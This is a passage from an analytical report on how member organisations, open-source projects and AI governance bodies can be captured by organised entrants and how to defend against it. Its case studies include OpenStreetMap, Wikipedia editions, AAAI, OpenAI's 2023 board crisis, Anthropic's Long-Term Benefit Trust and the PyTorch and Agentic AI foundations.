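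Higher turnout raises the price of a voting bloc, but only a little. In 2019, 562 people voted on the resolution that was open to every member. A year later 765 did, according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Annual General Meetings/2020/Suggested resolutions* (2020). A bloc of 100 extra voters would have cast 15% of the ballots in the first vote and nearly 12% in the second. To reach 15% again, it would have needed 136 people, which at £15 each raises the price from £1,500 to £2,040. Offering free membership also left the paid route open.

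A stricter proposal was to let only active mappers vote. Commenters under Steve and Guillaume's post objected that a bot could fake mapping activity, and that people who write software or organise the annual conference may have no time to map. In 2020, members voted 604 to 128 for work on some kind of membership prerequisite, and by a similar margin for an investigation into paid votes.

The Open Source Geospatial Foundation (OSGeo), which supports free mapping software, argued over the same question in August 2017. Its voters, called charter members, elect both the board and new charter members. Nominees received an email saying that their duties included protecting OSGeo against "a hostile takeover". Safavi (2017) asked in *Hostile Takeover* what this meant, because the bylaws did not mention it and her own nominees had found it strange.

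Garnett (2017) replied that at other nonprofits, lax entry rules had let newcomers from one community dominate the choice of board, and that this could happen without ill intent. Warmerdam (2017) said he had worried early on that another community, such as OpenStreetMap's enthusiasts, might swamp OSGeo by accident. Charter membership was meant to keep the organisation close to its original mission. Another participant recalled that the Sierra Club election was still a fresh memory when OSGeo began in 2006. Andy (2017) quoted the opposite view, that only "broad participation by passionate stakeholders" could make a nonprofit "truly unhijackable". Safavi suggested asking charter members to preserve the foundation's integrity instead.

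Both sides have a point, because they feared different things. Broad participation protects an organisation from a small bloc that buys or fakes votes, but not from many sincere people who want it to do something else, which was Warmerdam's worry. Existing members can keep such people out by choosing new members themselves, as OSGeo's do. But if most of the people who care enough to join want a different mission, it's hard to call it capture.

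The number of members matters less than how many take part. The Sierra Club's 750,000 members gave it little protection when turnout was 8.7%. The OpenStreetMap Foundation had 1,971 eligible voters in 2024 and received 740 votes.

### Ballots, staggered terms and balance rules

None of these cases tested the single transferable vote against a bloc of entrants. The OSI used it, but its board removed the reformers before the count. The mathematical case for it is sound, but it would not have helped in Boston or Sweden, where people voted yes or no on a single document.

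Staggered terms helped the Sierra Club but did not decide the result. The insurgents lost, and with only three allies on the board they could not have won a majority before 2006. At Island Landmarks, by contrast, newcomers replaced the whole board in one evening. OpenStreetMap's foundation used to have a third of its directors retire at each election. Since 2019, everyone who has served more than 18 months must retire, which on average puts half the board up for election each year. Members wanted predictable terms, but the change lets an organised slate gain more from a single good year.

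Balance rules have a poor record, mostly because organisations applied them at the wrong stage or to the wrong unit. The electrical code's panels had a balance rule, but the meeting that overturned their decision had none. Sweden limited each enterprise to one vote, which did not prevent 23 enterprises from turning up to vote. The closest to a success was the pair of thresholds that defeated Office Open XML in the first international ballot, but this delayed approval by only seven months.

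The OpenInfra Foundation, which oversees open-source infrastructure software, uses a stronger combination of defences. Individual members elect eight of its 24 directors by single transferable vote, and corporate members fill the other 16 seats. For the January 2026 election, voters had to have joined at least 176 days earlier, and candidates needed ten nominations. No company may have more than three directors on the board.

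With eight seats, any bloc with just over a ninth of the votes is sure to win one, so the ballot alone would not keep a company out. The cap starts to matter when a company could win four seats, which takes about 44% of the votes, or three if it already holds a corporate seat. None of the cases in the table tested this combination. The combination limits what anyone can gain by recruiting individuals, but only by giving two-thirds of the board to corporate members.

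### Open rules and outside bodies

The case for combining formal rules with open access to authority rests on Serbian Wikipedia having avoided the factional capture that Croatian Wikipedia suffered. The Wikimedia Foundation's 2026 bans have made it less certain that it did. Openness without rules is not enough, since xz Utils was open to anyone who did good work, and Jia Tan got in that way.

One steward whom Kharazian and colleagues interviewed thought private groups of administrators posed little risk on mature editions, because those editions have "existing power structures in place" that are difficult to subvert. This is probably true, but it means part of the protection comes from incumbents who are hard to dislodge.

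Outside bodies have the best record of ending captures, but they act slowly. Volunteers from other Wikipedia editions removed the Croatian group after seven years of formal complaints, and the Wikimedia Foundation acted on the Chinese edition after repeated local votes had failed. Opponents of both groups had no way to win without someone above the captured institution.

These bodies have usually acted on procedural breaches they could prove and avoided judging a group's purpose. Sockpuppets were probably the decisive evidence against the Croatian group, and the Swedish institute annulled its vote because one participant had voted twice. In Boston, where Allied had broken no rule, the fire protection association let the vote stand. The judges in Island Landmarks relied on the wording of the bylaws. An institution that wants outside help therefore needs rules specific enough for an outsider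 to recognise a breach.

The drawback of relying on an outside body is that members cannot check its decisions. The demoted Chinese administrators never learned why they were demoted, and Serbian editors still don't know the reasons for the 2026 bans.

### Vetting and self-perpetuating boards

Vetting new members worked for the RSPCA, which kept out most of the hunt supporters. But the charity lost goodwill, and vetting took longer because a court made it hear each applicant. Vetting candidates for office is very effective at removing opponents but untested as a defence against takeover. Neither the OSI nor Wikimedia is known to have stopped an entryist that way, since the people they removed were known volunteers or open critics.

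It also excludes fewer outsiders than its supporters may expect. The Sierra Club's rejected proposal would have required candidates to have been members for five years and to have held earlier posts in the club. According to their ally Paul Watson, two of the 2004 insurgents had been members for longer than that, so only the second condition would have excluded them, by limiting the board to people who had already risen through the club.

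OpenStreetMap's foundation adopted a milder rule in 2019, which requires directors to have been members for 180 days. Anyone can check this against the membership list. Ninety per cent of voters approved the rule.

A self-perpetuating board chooses its own members, so recruits have no elections to win. Before voting to cancel its 2026 election, the board of the Open Source Initiative (2026) discussed taking recommendations for directors with the experience, skills and knowledge it needed. None of the cases involves entrants attacking a self-perpetuating board, and this kind of board has an obvious appeal for a body with fewer than 500 members.

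But xz Utils was in effect self-perpetuating too, because its one maintainer chose who would share his powers, and the attacker only had to win him over. A board of a dozen is harder to deceive than one tired volunteer, but an attacker can use the same method of being useful, waiting, and getting recommended. If the wrong person is already inside, there are no voters to correct the mistake. The board of Island Landmarks also answered to nobody in practice, and the house closed to the public under it. Its rescue depended on open membership, which a self-perpetuating board would have removed.

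### Leaving to start a rival

People on the losing side can also leave, and in open projects they can take a copy of the work with them. This never dislodged the group in control in the cases covered here. Some Croatian editors gave up on the captured edition, and one interviewee described the Serbo-Croatian edition as a project for "refugees" from nationalist disputes elsewhere, but readers and search engines stayed with the Croatian edition.

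The editors who left Chinese Wikipedia after the Wikimedia Foundation's bans built a substantial rival. This gave them somewhere to work and gave the remaining editors some peace, but the rival didn't have Wikipedia's name or readers and was still subject to censorship. Leaving with a copy protects the work more than the institution. It works better for software, where a distribution can switch to another version of a package in a day, as Debian did with xz.

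### When defences protect the incumbents

Nearly every defence above makes life harder for newcomers, most of whom are harmless. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1915 that large organisations tend towards oligarchy anyway, with a small group of leaders taking over decision-making and then developing interests of its own.

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, tested this on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by the company Wikia, using every edit from 2004 to April 2010. As a wiki gained contributors:

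- it became less likely to appoint new administrators. The odds fell by about a fifth for each log-unit increase in contributors, which is a 2.7-fold increase if the logarithms are natural;
- its administrators did more of the administrative work. A 1% increase in accounts went with a 3% increase in their contributions, holding the total amount of such work constant;
- they reversed more edits by experienced contributors, about 5% more for each 1% increase in accounts, again allowing for how much those contributors wrote.

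Shaw and Hill concluded that, on average, a small group present from the start monopolises formal authority in a wiki and uses it to restrict other experienced members. The wikis may have appointed fewer new administrators over time simply because they already had enough. The restrictions on experienced members are harder to justify, because those people already knew how the wiki worked. Some of the wikis looked much more democratic than others, but Shaw and Hill could not say why.

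Nathan Schneider blames the design of the software. In *Implicit Feudalism* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2021), he compares online groups unfavourably with his mother's garden club, whose written rules give members a way to settle conflicts, whereas few people have ever voted in a Facebook group's election. He argues in *Admins, Mods, and Benevolent Dictators for Life* that popular platforms give each community's administrators absolute power and leave competition between communities as the main check on quality. In *Governable Spaces*, he fears that people get used to this and become more tolerant of autocrats elsewhere.

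Software defaults can't fully explain an institution's rules, since Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia developed very different rules on the same software. Schneider's remedy, written rules that let members remove their leaders, also carries a risk that he doesn't address in these passages. Sixty islanders on Vashon Island used exactly this kind of rule. An institution that lets honest members remove its leaders also lets organised ones do so, and it can only make organising harder.

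Defences against capture differ in how easily a board can apply them selectively. A 90-day wait, published long in advance, applies to the board's friends as much as to its critics. But a board can choose whom to target if it has the power to reject an applicant without giving a reason, or to set a new condition after the polls close. Where an institution needs a discretionary power, it should at least give the reason to the person affected and let someone else review the decision.

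Unlike the other organisations, OpenStreetMap's foundation also limited how long directors could stay. On the same ballot that made entry harder, its members barred anyone elected three times in the last eight board elections from standing again. A permanent limit failed by 268 votes to 130 because changes to the articles need 75%. That threshold would also stop entrants with a bare majority from rewriting the rules, but here it protected long-serving directors. The board also kept its power to appoint someone who could no longer stand.

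### What the evidence leaves out

Every case in the table became public because somebody complained, sued or investigated, so takeovers that nobody contested are missing. Small ones may survive only in local records. Minutes from OCA (2019), a South African civic association, mention in passing that people with fraudulent memberships had "captured" its annual meeting in October 2017. When the association met in September 2019, 26 votes were available and the quorum was 15 people, so eight people could have carried a motion if only a quorum attended. The chair's side wrote the minutes, and the people it accused may describe the episode differently.

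Successful defences are missing from the record too. A group that reads the bylaws, finds a six-month wait and gives up leaves no trace, so a rule that looks untested may have been working for years. The two gaps bias the evidence in opposite directions, and nobody knows which has the larger effect.

The cases also differ in almost everything besides their defences. Only the Croatian and Serbian editions come close to a matched pair, and they differed in both of the protections the researchers wanted to compare. The other judgements each rest on one or two cases and on participants' accounts. The OpenStreetMap case is unusually well documented, but most of the documents come from the organisation that was defending itself.

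Better evidence would not be hard to collect, because many membership organisations already know when each member joined, how many voted and when the rules changed. Researchers could compare how often membership jumps suddenly before elections in organisations with and without a waiting period, to see whether the rule discourages such jumps.

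## AI safety organisations

Most AI safety campaign groups and research institutes have boards that choose their own members, so a faction usually could not take one over by joining and winning an election. The organisations that give new members a vote are mainly scientific societies, for which safety is one subject among many.

### Who can vote

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the clearest example of a member-governed organisation. It is a scientific society under California law, and its purposes include promoting the responsible use of AI. Its regular members elect 12 councillors and a president-elect, while student members cannot vote.

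Its European counterpart, EurAI, admits only national AI associations with at least 25 active members, and a new association needs two-thirds of the votes cast by existing members' representatives to join. To pack EurAI, a group would first have to found or capture several national associations.

A small society with open membership is much easier to take over. Under the bylaws of the AI for Good Foundation (2015), a nonprofit that promotes socially useful AI, members elect the directors at an annual meeting, and 20 members are a quorum. If only 20 came, 11 could choose the whole board. The foundation may have changed these rules since.

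Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, supplies much of AI safety's staff and money. Its national groups' exposure to capture depends on their legal form. The German group is a registered association. Unless the bylaws provide otherwise, the members of such an association elect its board, and changing its purpose requires every member's consent. Under these defaults, entrants could win the board but could not lawfully redirect the association if any member withheld consent.

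PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, has no such electorate at the international level. PauseAI's *Legal Information* describes a Dutch foundation with a board of three, and Dutch law does not allow a foundation to have members. National groups typically have their own legal entities, so winning over one board would not give control of the others. Volunteers sign up, have a one-to-one onboarding call, and join a local group or a team. Each team leader runs a chat channel and a shared folder, according to PauseAI. A patient newcomer could gain influence there by being useful, as Jia Tan did at xz Utils, though the board could take that influence away.

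The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI grew out of a steering committee under the computer scientist Stuart Russell and became a nonprofit in November 2024. CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian group, announced that the association had appointed CDAC's director to its first Council. Appointing leaders makes sense for a new body, but it is unclear whether affiliates or individuals will ever elect them.

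Research nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley typically have self-perpetuating boards, like most American charities.

The best-known fights for control in AI safety have been between insiders, and the losers tend to leave. PauseAI is committed to lawful protest, so campaigners who wanted to blockade AI companies formed a separate group, Stop AI, in 2024. This pattern is weak evidence that AI safety organisations resist entryism, because few of them have votes that an entrant could use.

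### What it would take to win AAAI

AAAI's bylaws are detailed enough to calculate the price of a takeover if membership and turnout are known. Those figures are missing, so this example assumes that AAAI has 5,000 regular members and that 500 of them vote.

The governing council has 16 votes. Twelve belong to the elected councillors, who serve staggered three-year terms, and four to the officers: the president, president-elect, past president and secretary-treasurer. Members elect four councillors each year. Each voter may choose up to four candidates, and the four with the most votes win.

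If the nominating committee nominates eight candidates and the regulars spread their votes evenly, each candidate gets 250, and 251 disciplined entrants win all four seats. If the regulars unite behind four candidates, the entrants need 501.

Two such wins would give the entrants eight of the 16 votes, enough to block decisions but not to make them. The ninth vote could come from the president-elect, whom members choose every second year. But only the nominating committee can put names on the ballot for that post, and the bylaws mention write-in votes only for councillors. Without that vote, the entrants would have to win a third election, which would give them 12 of the 16 votes. They could then make it harder for others to join by raising the dues and tightening the qualifications for membership.

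A candidate for councillor who stands by petition needs signatures from 5% of the voting members, or from 500 of them, at least four months before the election. Entrants could avoid this requirement by privately agreeing on four names and writing them in on their ballots. Longstanding members might not learn about the slate until the votes were counted.

AAAI has no fixed waiting period either. Anyone who is a regular member when the first ballots go out can vote, unless the council has set an earlier cut-off, up to 60 days before. But AAAI has to accept an application before the applicant becomes a member. That clause, which Island Landmarks lacked, would let the council hold up several hundred suspicious applications if somebody noticed them in time.

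Entrants might also try to avoid the staggered terms altogether. In this example, the 501 entrants would make up 9% of the members, and 5% can call a special meeting. Members can rewrite the bylaws, and California law lets them remove directors without cause. AAAI has a good defence against a packed meeting like the one in Boston. Members cannot vote by proxy, the council must agree to the time and place, and it may send a written ballot to every voting member before the meeting. With a written ballot, all 5,000 regulars could vote, not only those willing to travel.

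A six-month waiting period would change none of these numbers, and it would delay the entrants only once, since they could vote in every later election. It would help by giving existing members warning. If a jump in applications raised their turnout to 23%, as in the Sierra Club election, 1,150 of them would vote. Even if their votes were spread evenly over eight candidates, each candidate would get 575, so the entrants would need 576 people instead of 251. The wait would hardly weaken the defenders, because they would draw their extra votes from the 4,500 existing members who do not normally vote, and an honest newcomer would miss one election at most.

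The single transferable vote would directly change the result. The table shows how many of the four seats the entrants would win in one year against 500 regular voters.

| Voting method | 251 entrants | 501 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Current rules, regulars spread over eight candidates | 4 | 4 |
| Current rules, regulars united behind four | 0 | 4 |
| Single transferable vote | 1 | 2 |

With 501 entrants and 500 regulars there are 1,001 ballots and the quota is 201, so each side wins two seats. To take three seats in a year, the entrants would need more than 750 people. The drawback is that 126 entrants could be sure of one seat every year, however united the regulars were. After three such elections they would hold three of the council's 16 votes, too few to block a decision, which a scientific society can probably tolerate.

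Neither change would deal with a company whose staff are already members. The bylaws limit AAAI's paid staff and their relatives to 49% of the council but set no limit for any one employer. According to AAAI's published list of officers and councillors, the past president and two councillors work at IBM Research. A large laboratory employs many eminent researchers, so this need not mean anything, but a balance rule would limit this kind of concentration.

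### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's board lost control in five days, even though the organisation had no members who could vote the directors out. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors and controlled a profit-making subsidiary. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary but had no board seat or vote. The nonprofit's mission was to make sure that advanced AI benefited humanity, and the board could dismiss the chief executive if it thought the mission required it.

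Three directors had left earlier that year, which reduced the board to six. On Friday 17 November, four of the six dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board and gave no examples.

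The legal power of OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman was not in serious doubt, but the board could not stop staff from leaving. The staff had strong reasons to want Altman back, as many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, which his dismissal put at risk. Brockman resigned the same day Altman was dismissed. The following Monday, Microsoft offered both men jobs, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned.

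By late Tuesday the directors had agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined. Altman regained his board seat the following March. The change followed the ordinary rules, since the departing directors resigned and the board filled its own vacancies. Under those rules, nobody outside the board could vote to remove the new directors.

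Accounts differ on who captured whom. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Some of Altman's supporters saw the four directors as the faction and pointed to Toner's and McCauley's connections with effective altruism. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

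The staff had no vote on the board's decision but got it reversed. They campaigned openly, which counts against calling this a covert takeover, though they had outside help, since Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable. The hardest question is whether the reversal served OpenAI's purpose. According to the employees' letter, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If the mission was to build AI safely or not at all, that was a defensible position for a charity's board. The employees thought it proved that the directors were unfit to oversee OpenAI.

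The same structure gave better protection against a buyer. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest. The board refused unanimously, and Musk could not appeal to the members because the nonprofit had none.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated conditions. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new public benefit corporation (a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit) and can remove them. After the reorganisation, the Foundation owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation's board still chooses its own members, and almost all of its directors also sat on the company's board. This overlap makes another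 clash like the one in 2023 less likely, but mostly because the directors are overseeing themselves.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and put a separate body above its board. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which Anthropic published in 2023, describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company who would eventually elect a majority of its directors.

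The trust reached that majority before the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. It elects four of the seven directors, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. As Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out, a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Ordinary shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%. Buying shares therefore cannot win control while the founders' share exists, whatever the buyer spends. That share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained, but the trust's share has no expiry date. After the founders' share lapses, the board will move to staggered three-year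 terms, a traditional defence against hostile takeovers, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

The trust's power can still change. In 2023 Anthropic expected the trustees to agree most amendments with the board or with the other stockholders. It also described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority, which Anthropic did not specify, rose as the trust gained power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from early October 2026, found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted in Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), complained days before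 the filing that the trust's governing terms were still secret.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees get their own class of shares, which vote only on limited matters. Outside investors seem to have less say than the 2023 description suggested. According to Zinner, Amazon and Google owned about 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the sale, but in shares with no general vote.

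OpenAI's chief executive and nearly all its staff defeated its board, and Anthropic's founders and staff have a formal way to do the same. A vote under known rules is more orderly than a threat to resign en masse over a weekend. But Anthropic's trust exists for the rare case in which the company's leaders and the public interest diverge, and in that case it would most need to withstand the founders and employees.

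An outsider who wanted to capture the trust would have to persuade its trustees, who choose one another by majority vote for one-year terms with no limit on renewal. Three allies among the five could decline to renew the other two and control all five places within about a year, which would give them control of four board seats. But the short terms also let the trustees drop a bad appointment quickly.

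The trust's membership has already changed almost completely without any outside vote. Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. Those who had left included Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Shah was serving with a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and one seat was vacant. Nothing suggests a plot, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

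Vacancies can also weaken the trust. According to loops, one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie, so the trust's directors lacked a working majority until the trustees filled the seat.

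## Open-weight model communities and AI software foundations

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can keep a copy, so who controls the developer afterwards matters less for that model, though it still matters for the next one. Companies, volunteer communities and software foundations differ in who chooses what to release, owns the name, holds the accounts that people download from, and controls the money.

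### Three kinds of control

| | Company that releases a model | Volunteer community | Software foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Managers | Whoever runs the training and has upload rights | Each project's maintainers |
| Name | The company | The community's legal body, if it has one | The foundation's host |
| Download accounts | Employees | A few administrators | Maintainers or the host |
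| Money | The company's budget | Donors of cash and computing time | A board made up mostly of sponsors |

Users of a company's model have no vote, so nobody can take the model over by joining its user community. The company can even control what others call the models they build from it. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires anyone who publishes a model built from it to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

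EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server and became a nonprofit in 2023. Anyone could join the conversation, but training a large model takes far more computing power than volunteers own. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the computing power for GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's largest early model. A donor like that has no vote, but it can prevent the next model from being trained by withdrawing its support.

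LAION, which publishes datasets for training image models, is a registered association in Germany, so by default its members elect the board. Joining a public chat server does not in itself make anyone a member, so a large group of newcomers there could join discussions but not vote.

Accounts with upload rights are an easier target. Programs often fetch a model by name from a site such as Hugging Face, so someone who controls one of these accounts could replace the files that many users receive. The attack on xz Utils worked in much the same way, but a tampered model would be harder to detect than tampered software. An outsider can check a program by rebuilding it from its public code and comparing the result, but rebuilding a large model means paying for the training again, and two training runs rarely produce identical parameters.

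Foundations deliberately split the four powers. PyTorch, the software library that researchers use to build and train many AI models, belongs to a fund inside the Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Under the PyTorch Foundation's charter, as amended in January 2026, a Governing Board approves the budget, while the Linux Foundation holds the money and the trademarks. The board cannot set the rules for contributing code, choose the licence or decide who becomes a maintainer. The one exception is that four-fifths of the board can remove PyTorch's lead maintainer.

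The Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to host software for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its best-known project is the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools and data. Under the protocol's rules, its Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, appoint and remove the Core Maintainers below them, and administer all the project's infrastructure. The sponsors on the foundation's board do not run the protocol, so a sponsor who wanted to steer it would do better to win over the Lead Maintainers than the board.

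### What a board seat costs

Robertson (2026), in *How many open source board seats can sponsorship buy?*, counted the seats that companies had paid for at nine organisations, using their own pages as of 15 November 2026. She found written rules that give sponsors seats at two of them. Sponsors held six of the ten seats at the PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language PHP, and its rules allow them up to seven. At the OpenJS Foundation they held four of eight, or five if the chair's seat counts, and the rules set no limit. At a third, the MariaDB Foundation, five of nine directors represented companies, but she could not tell whether the companies had paid for those seats.

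A two-thirds vote at the PHP Foundation needs seven of the ten directors, so the four directors who don't hold sponsor seats can currently block it. If sponsors filled the seventh seat that the rules allow them, the remaining three could no longer do so.

The same count for the AI foundations gives much higher shares:

| | Seats tied to payment | Other seats |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation, July 2026 | 8 of the 8 listed | none |
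| LF AI & Data, June 2026 | 9 of the 11 listed | two committee chairs, from Intel and Red Hat |
| PyTorch Foundation, by charter | all but two at most | the technical council's chair and an optional nonprofit |
| PHP Foundation, November 2026 | 6 of 10 | four |
| OpenJS Foundation, November 2026 | 4 or 5 of 8 | three or four |

The first two rows come from the boards' published rosters, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* and LF AI & Data's *Governing Board, Elected Officers, & Staff*. LF AI & Data is another Linux Foundation fund that hosts AI projects. Its roster labels two people as representatives of the ordinary corporate members, and seven others appear to hold seats that come with the top tier of membership. The roster does not show which of the 11 can vote.

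The two foundations with published prices sell seats on different terms:

| Tier | PyTorch Foundation | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 a year for at least two years, with a guaranteed seat | $350,000 a year with a guaranteed seat, limited to eight members and sold out |
| Gold | $150,000, with one seat for every three members | $200,000, with one shared seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, with one seat for every ten members and three at most | $5,000 to $75,000, no seat |
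| Nonprofits | free, with one seat if the board wants to fill it | free, no seat |

Companies also have to belong to the Linux Foundation itself, which costs at least $5,000 a year.

At the PyTorch Foundation, Gold and Silver members only nominate people for their seats, and the sitting board picks among the nominees. This is a strong defence against packing the board. Thirty small companies could join as Silver members for a combined $150,000 a year plus Linux Foundation dues, but they would add at most three seats, and the board would choose who filled them. However, smaller sponsors' representatives then owe their places to the larger sponsors. The OpenInfra Foundation, by contrast, lets its Gold members elect eight directors themselves.

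A takeover of PyTorch's board would therefore have to go through the Platinum tier. Suppose the board has ten Platinum directors, two Gold, two Silver, one from the technical council and one from a nonprofit. Each new Platinum member adds a seat, so a hostile group would need 17 new memberships to outvote the existing 16 directors. That would cost $5.95 million a year, or $11.9 million for the two-year minimum. The group would then also choose the Gold and Silver directors. It still could not rewrite the charter, which takes two-thirds of the whole board and the Linux Foundation's approval, or remove the lead maintainer, which would take 27 of the 33 votes.

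Those 17 members would have to be separate companies, because the charter counts a member and any subsidiary in which it owns more than half the votes as one member. A coalition of companies with a shared interest could meet that condition openly. In September 2026 Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon joined as Platinum members, and each received a board seat and a technical council seat, according to Futurum's *PyTorch Foundation Deepens Chinese AI Ecosystem Ties* (2026). Ant Group joined as a Gold member on the same day. Alibaba owns about a third of Ant, which is below the threshold, so the charter treats them as separate members.

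These purchases show that the board's make-up can change within a day without a vote of its existing members. They do not resemble entryism, though. The companies joined in public, at a listed price, and they use the software. The charter also forbids the board to reject applicants for reasons it does not apply to everyone.

That route is closed at the Agentic AI Foundation because its Platinum places are gone. The eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the foundation's *Members* lists no other guaranteed seat. By October 2026 the foundation had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Gold members share one board seat, and Silver members and nonprofits have none. The Technical Committee, which reviews proposals for new projects, has one representative from each of the same eight companies. In *AAIF's First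 Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026) wrote as the board's chair that its job was to keep this technology from developing under "the proprietary control of a few companies". As evidence, he cited committee meetings that anyone can watch, working groups that all members can join, and a shared standard that OpenAI and Anthropic had built together.

Whether eight sponsors amount to a faction depends on the issue. Several of them sell competing models, and their rivalry is a real check on any one company that tries to bend a standard towards its own products. It is a poor check on proposals that all eight favour, such as a standard that suits large cloud providers or a rule that keeps the number of Platinum seats at eight.

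### Weighted votes and limits on one employer

Some projects let sponsors and individuals vote in the same election but give sponsors more votes. AlmaLinux, a free Linux distribution, adopted new bylaws in April 2026, months after it cancelled an election in progress because the election rules contradicted one another. *New bylaws, New election process* (Vasquez, 2026) lists 50 votes for a Platinum sponsor, 15 for a Gold sponsor, five for a Ruby or Silver sponsor, and one for an individual or a company that hosts copies for download. Voters elect a quarter of the board each year by ranked ballot.

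Weighted voting dilutes a packed vote. If 400 established individuals and 100 recruits voted, the recruits would have 20% of the total. Six Platinum sponsors would add 300 votes, which would cut the recruits' share to 12.5% but give the sponsors 37.5%. Individual membership is free, so the weights would mean little against someone who could pass off 300 invented people as members. To prevent this, AlmaLinux relies on a committee that reviews applications and a cut-off date 60 days before voting opens.

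Counting votes per sponsor does not limit how many seats one employer's staff hold. Robertson (2026), in *Who holds open source leadership when companies pay for the code?*, found a limit on seats per employer at three of the ten projects she compared: Node.js, OpenJS and the web-standards body W3C. WordPress, which makes website software, has none. Every year from 2018 to 2026, employees of Automattic, the company run by WordPress's co-founder, held between 13% and 26% of WordPress's team representative posts, more than any other employer's staff held. That share is far from control, though no other employer had more than three posts in a year. Robertson has worked for two other companies in the business and counts her own former post in the figures.

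The effect of an employer limit depends on whether companies with the same owner count as one employer. On LF AI & Data's roster, three corporate groups hold six of the 11 places: Intel has two, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have one each, and Huawei and its American research company Futurewei have one each. The OpenInfra Foundation's limit of three directors per company would not affect any of these groups. A limit of one per corporate group would cut their six places to three, but it would also remove the head of the technical council, an Intel employee whom the projects help to elect.

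The PyTorch Foundation's charter has the same gap. A company with a Platinum seat on the board can gain a second seat if its appointee to the technical council is elected the council's chair.

### What a copy protects

An open-source licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the code. Robertson (2026) points out in *What does an open source license decide, and what doesn't it?* that the licence does not give anyone a vote, an account, a board seat or control of the servers. If a faction captures a project, the people who leave can take everything published so far, but they lose everything the licence does not cover.

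In 2023, Juliette Reinders Folmer was the most active developer of PHP_CodeSniffer, a tool that checks PHP programs for style errors. She could change the code but could not log in to the two services that delivered new versions to users. She asked the company that owned the project to move it, and by her account she made her own copy after the company declined. Users' computers look for updates under the package's registered name, so fixes she released under a different name might not have reached them. According to Robertson (2026), in *Who can ship the next release if the maintainer leaves?*, the package kept its name when maintenance moved, which is why the handover worked.

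AI has made code easier to copy. In *The value of open source*, Bleasel (2026) replies to developers who fear that an agent could rebuild their product within a week. He argues that open code has always been easy to copy, and that the value lay in the trust that comes from reading the code, the ability to fix it, the community, a hosted version and the maintainers' experience. Cal.com, a scheduling service, drew the opposite conclusion and closed its source in April 2026. A faction that captures a project instead of copying it gains roughly the things Bleasel lists.

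A group that copies a model's weights can adapt the model cheaply but needs a new computing budget to train the next generation, whereas a group that copies a program can keep developing it with only skill and time. Copying a model therefore preserves that version but does little to preserve the institution that made it. If a faction took over a volunteer community that published models, its opponents would keep every past model but would have to find a new donor before they could train another.

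Copies also survive when a project withdraws a release for reasons unrelated to capture. In December 2023 LAION withdrew its largest dataset, a list of links to billions of images, after Stanford researchers found that some led to suspected child abuse material. It published a cleaned version the following August but could not recall the copies other people had already made. Whoever controls a community can likewise change what newcomers download, but not the copies people already have.

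### AI agents as contributors

Volunteer projects without elections have usually granted authority to people who do useful work. That worked as a filter because useful work took effort. Patch reviewers have noticed that an AI agent can now write a plausible patch from a one-sentence request.

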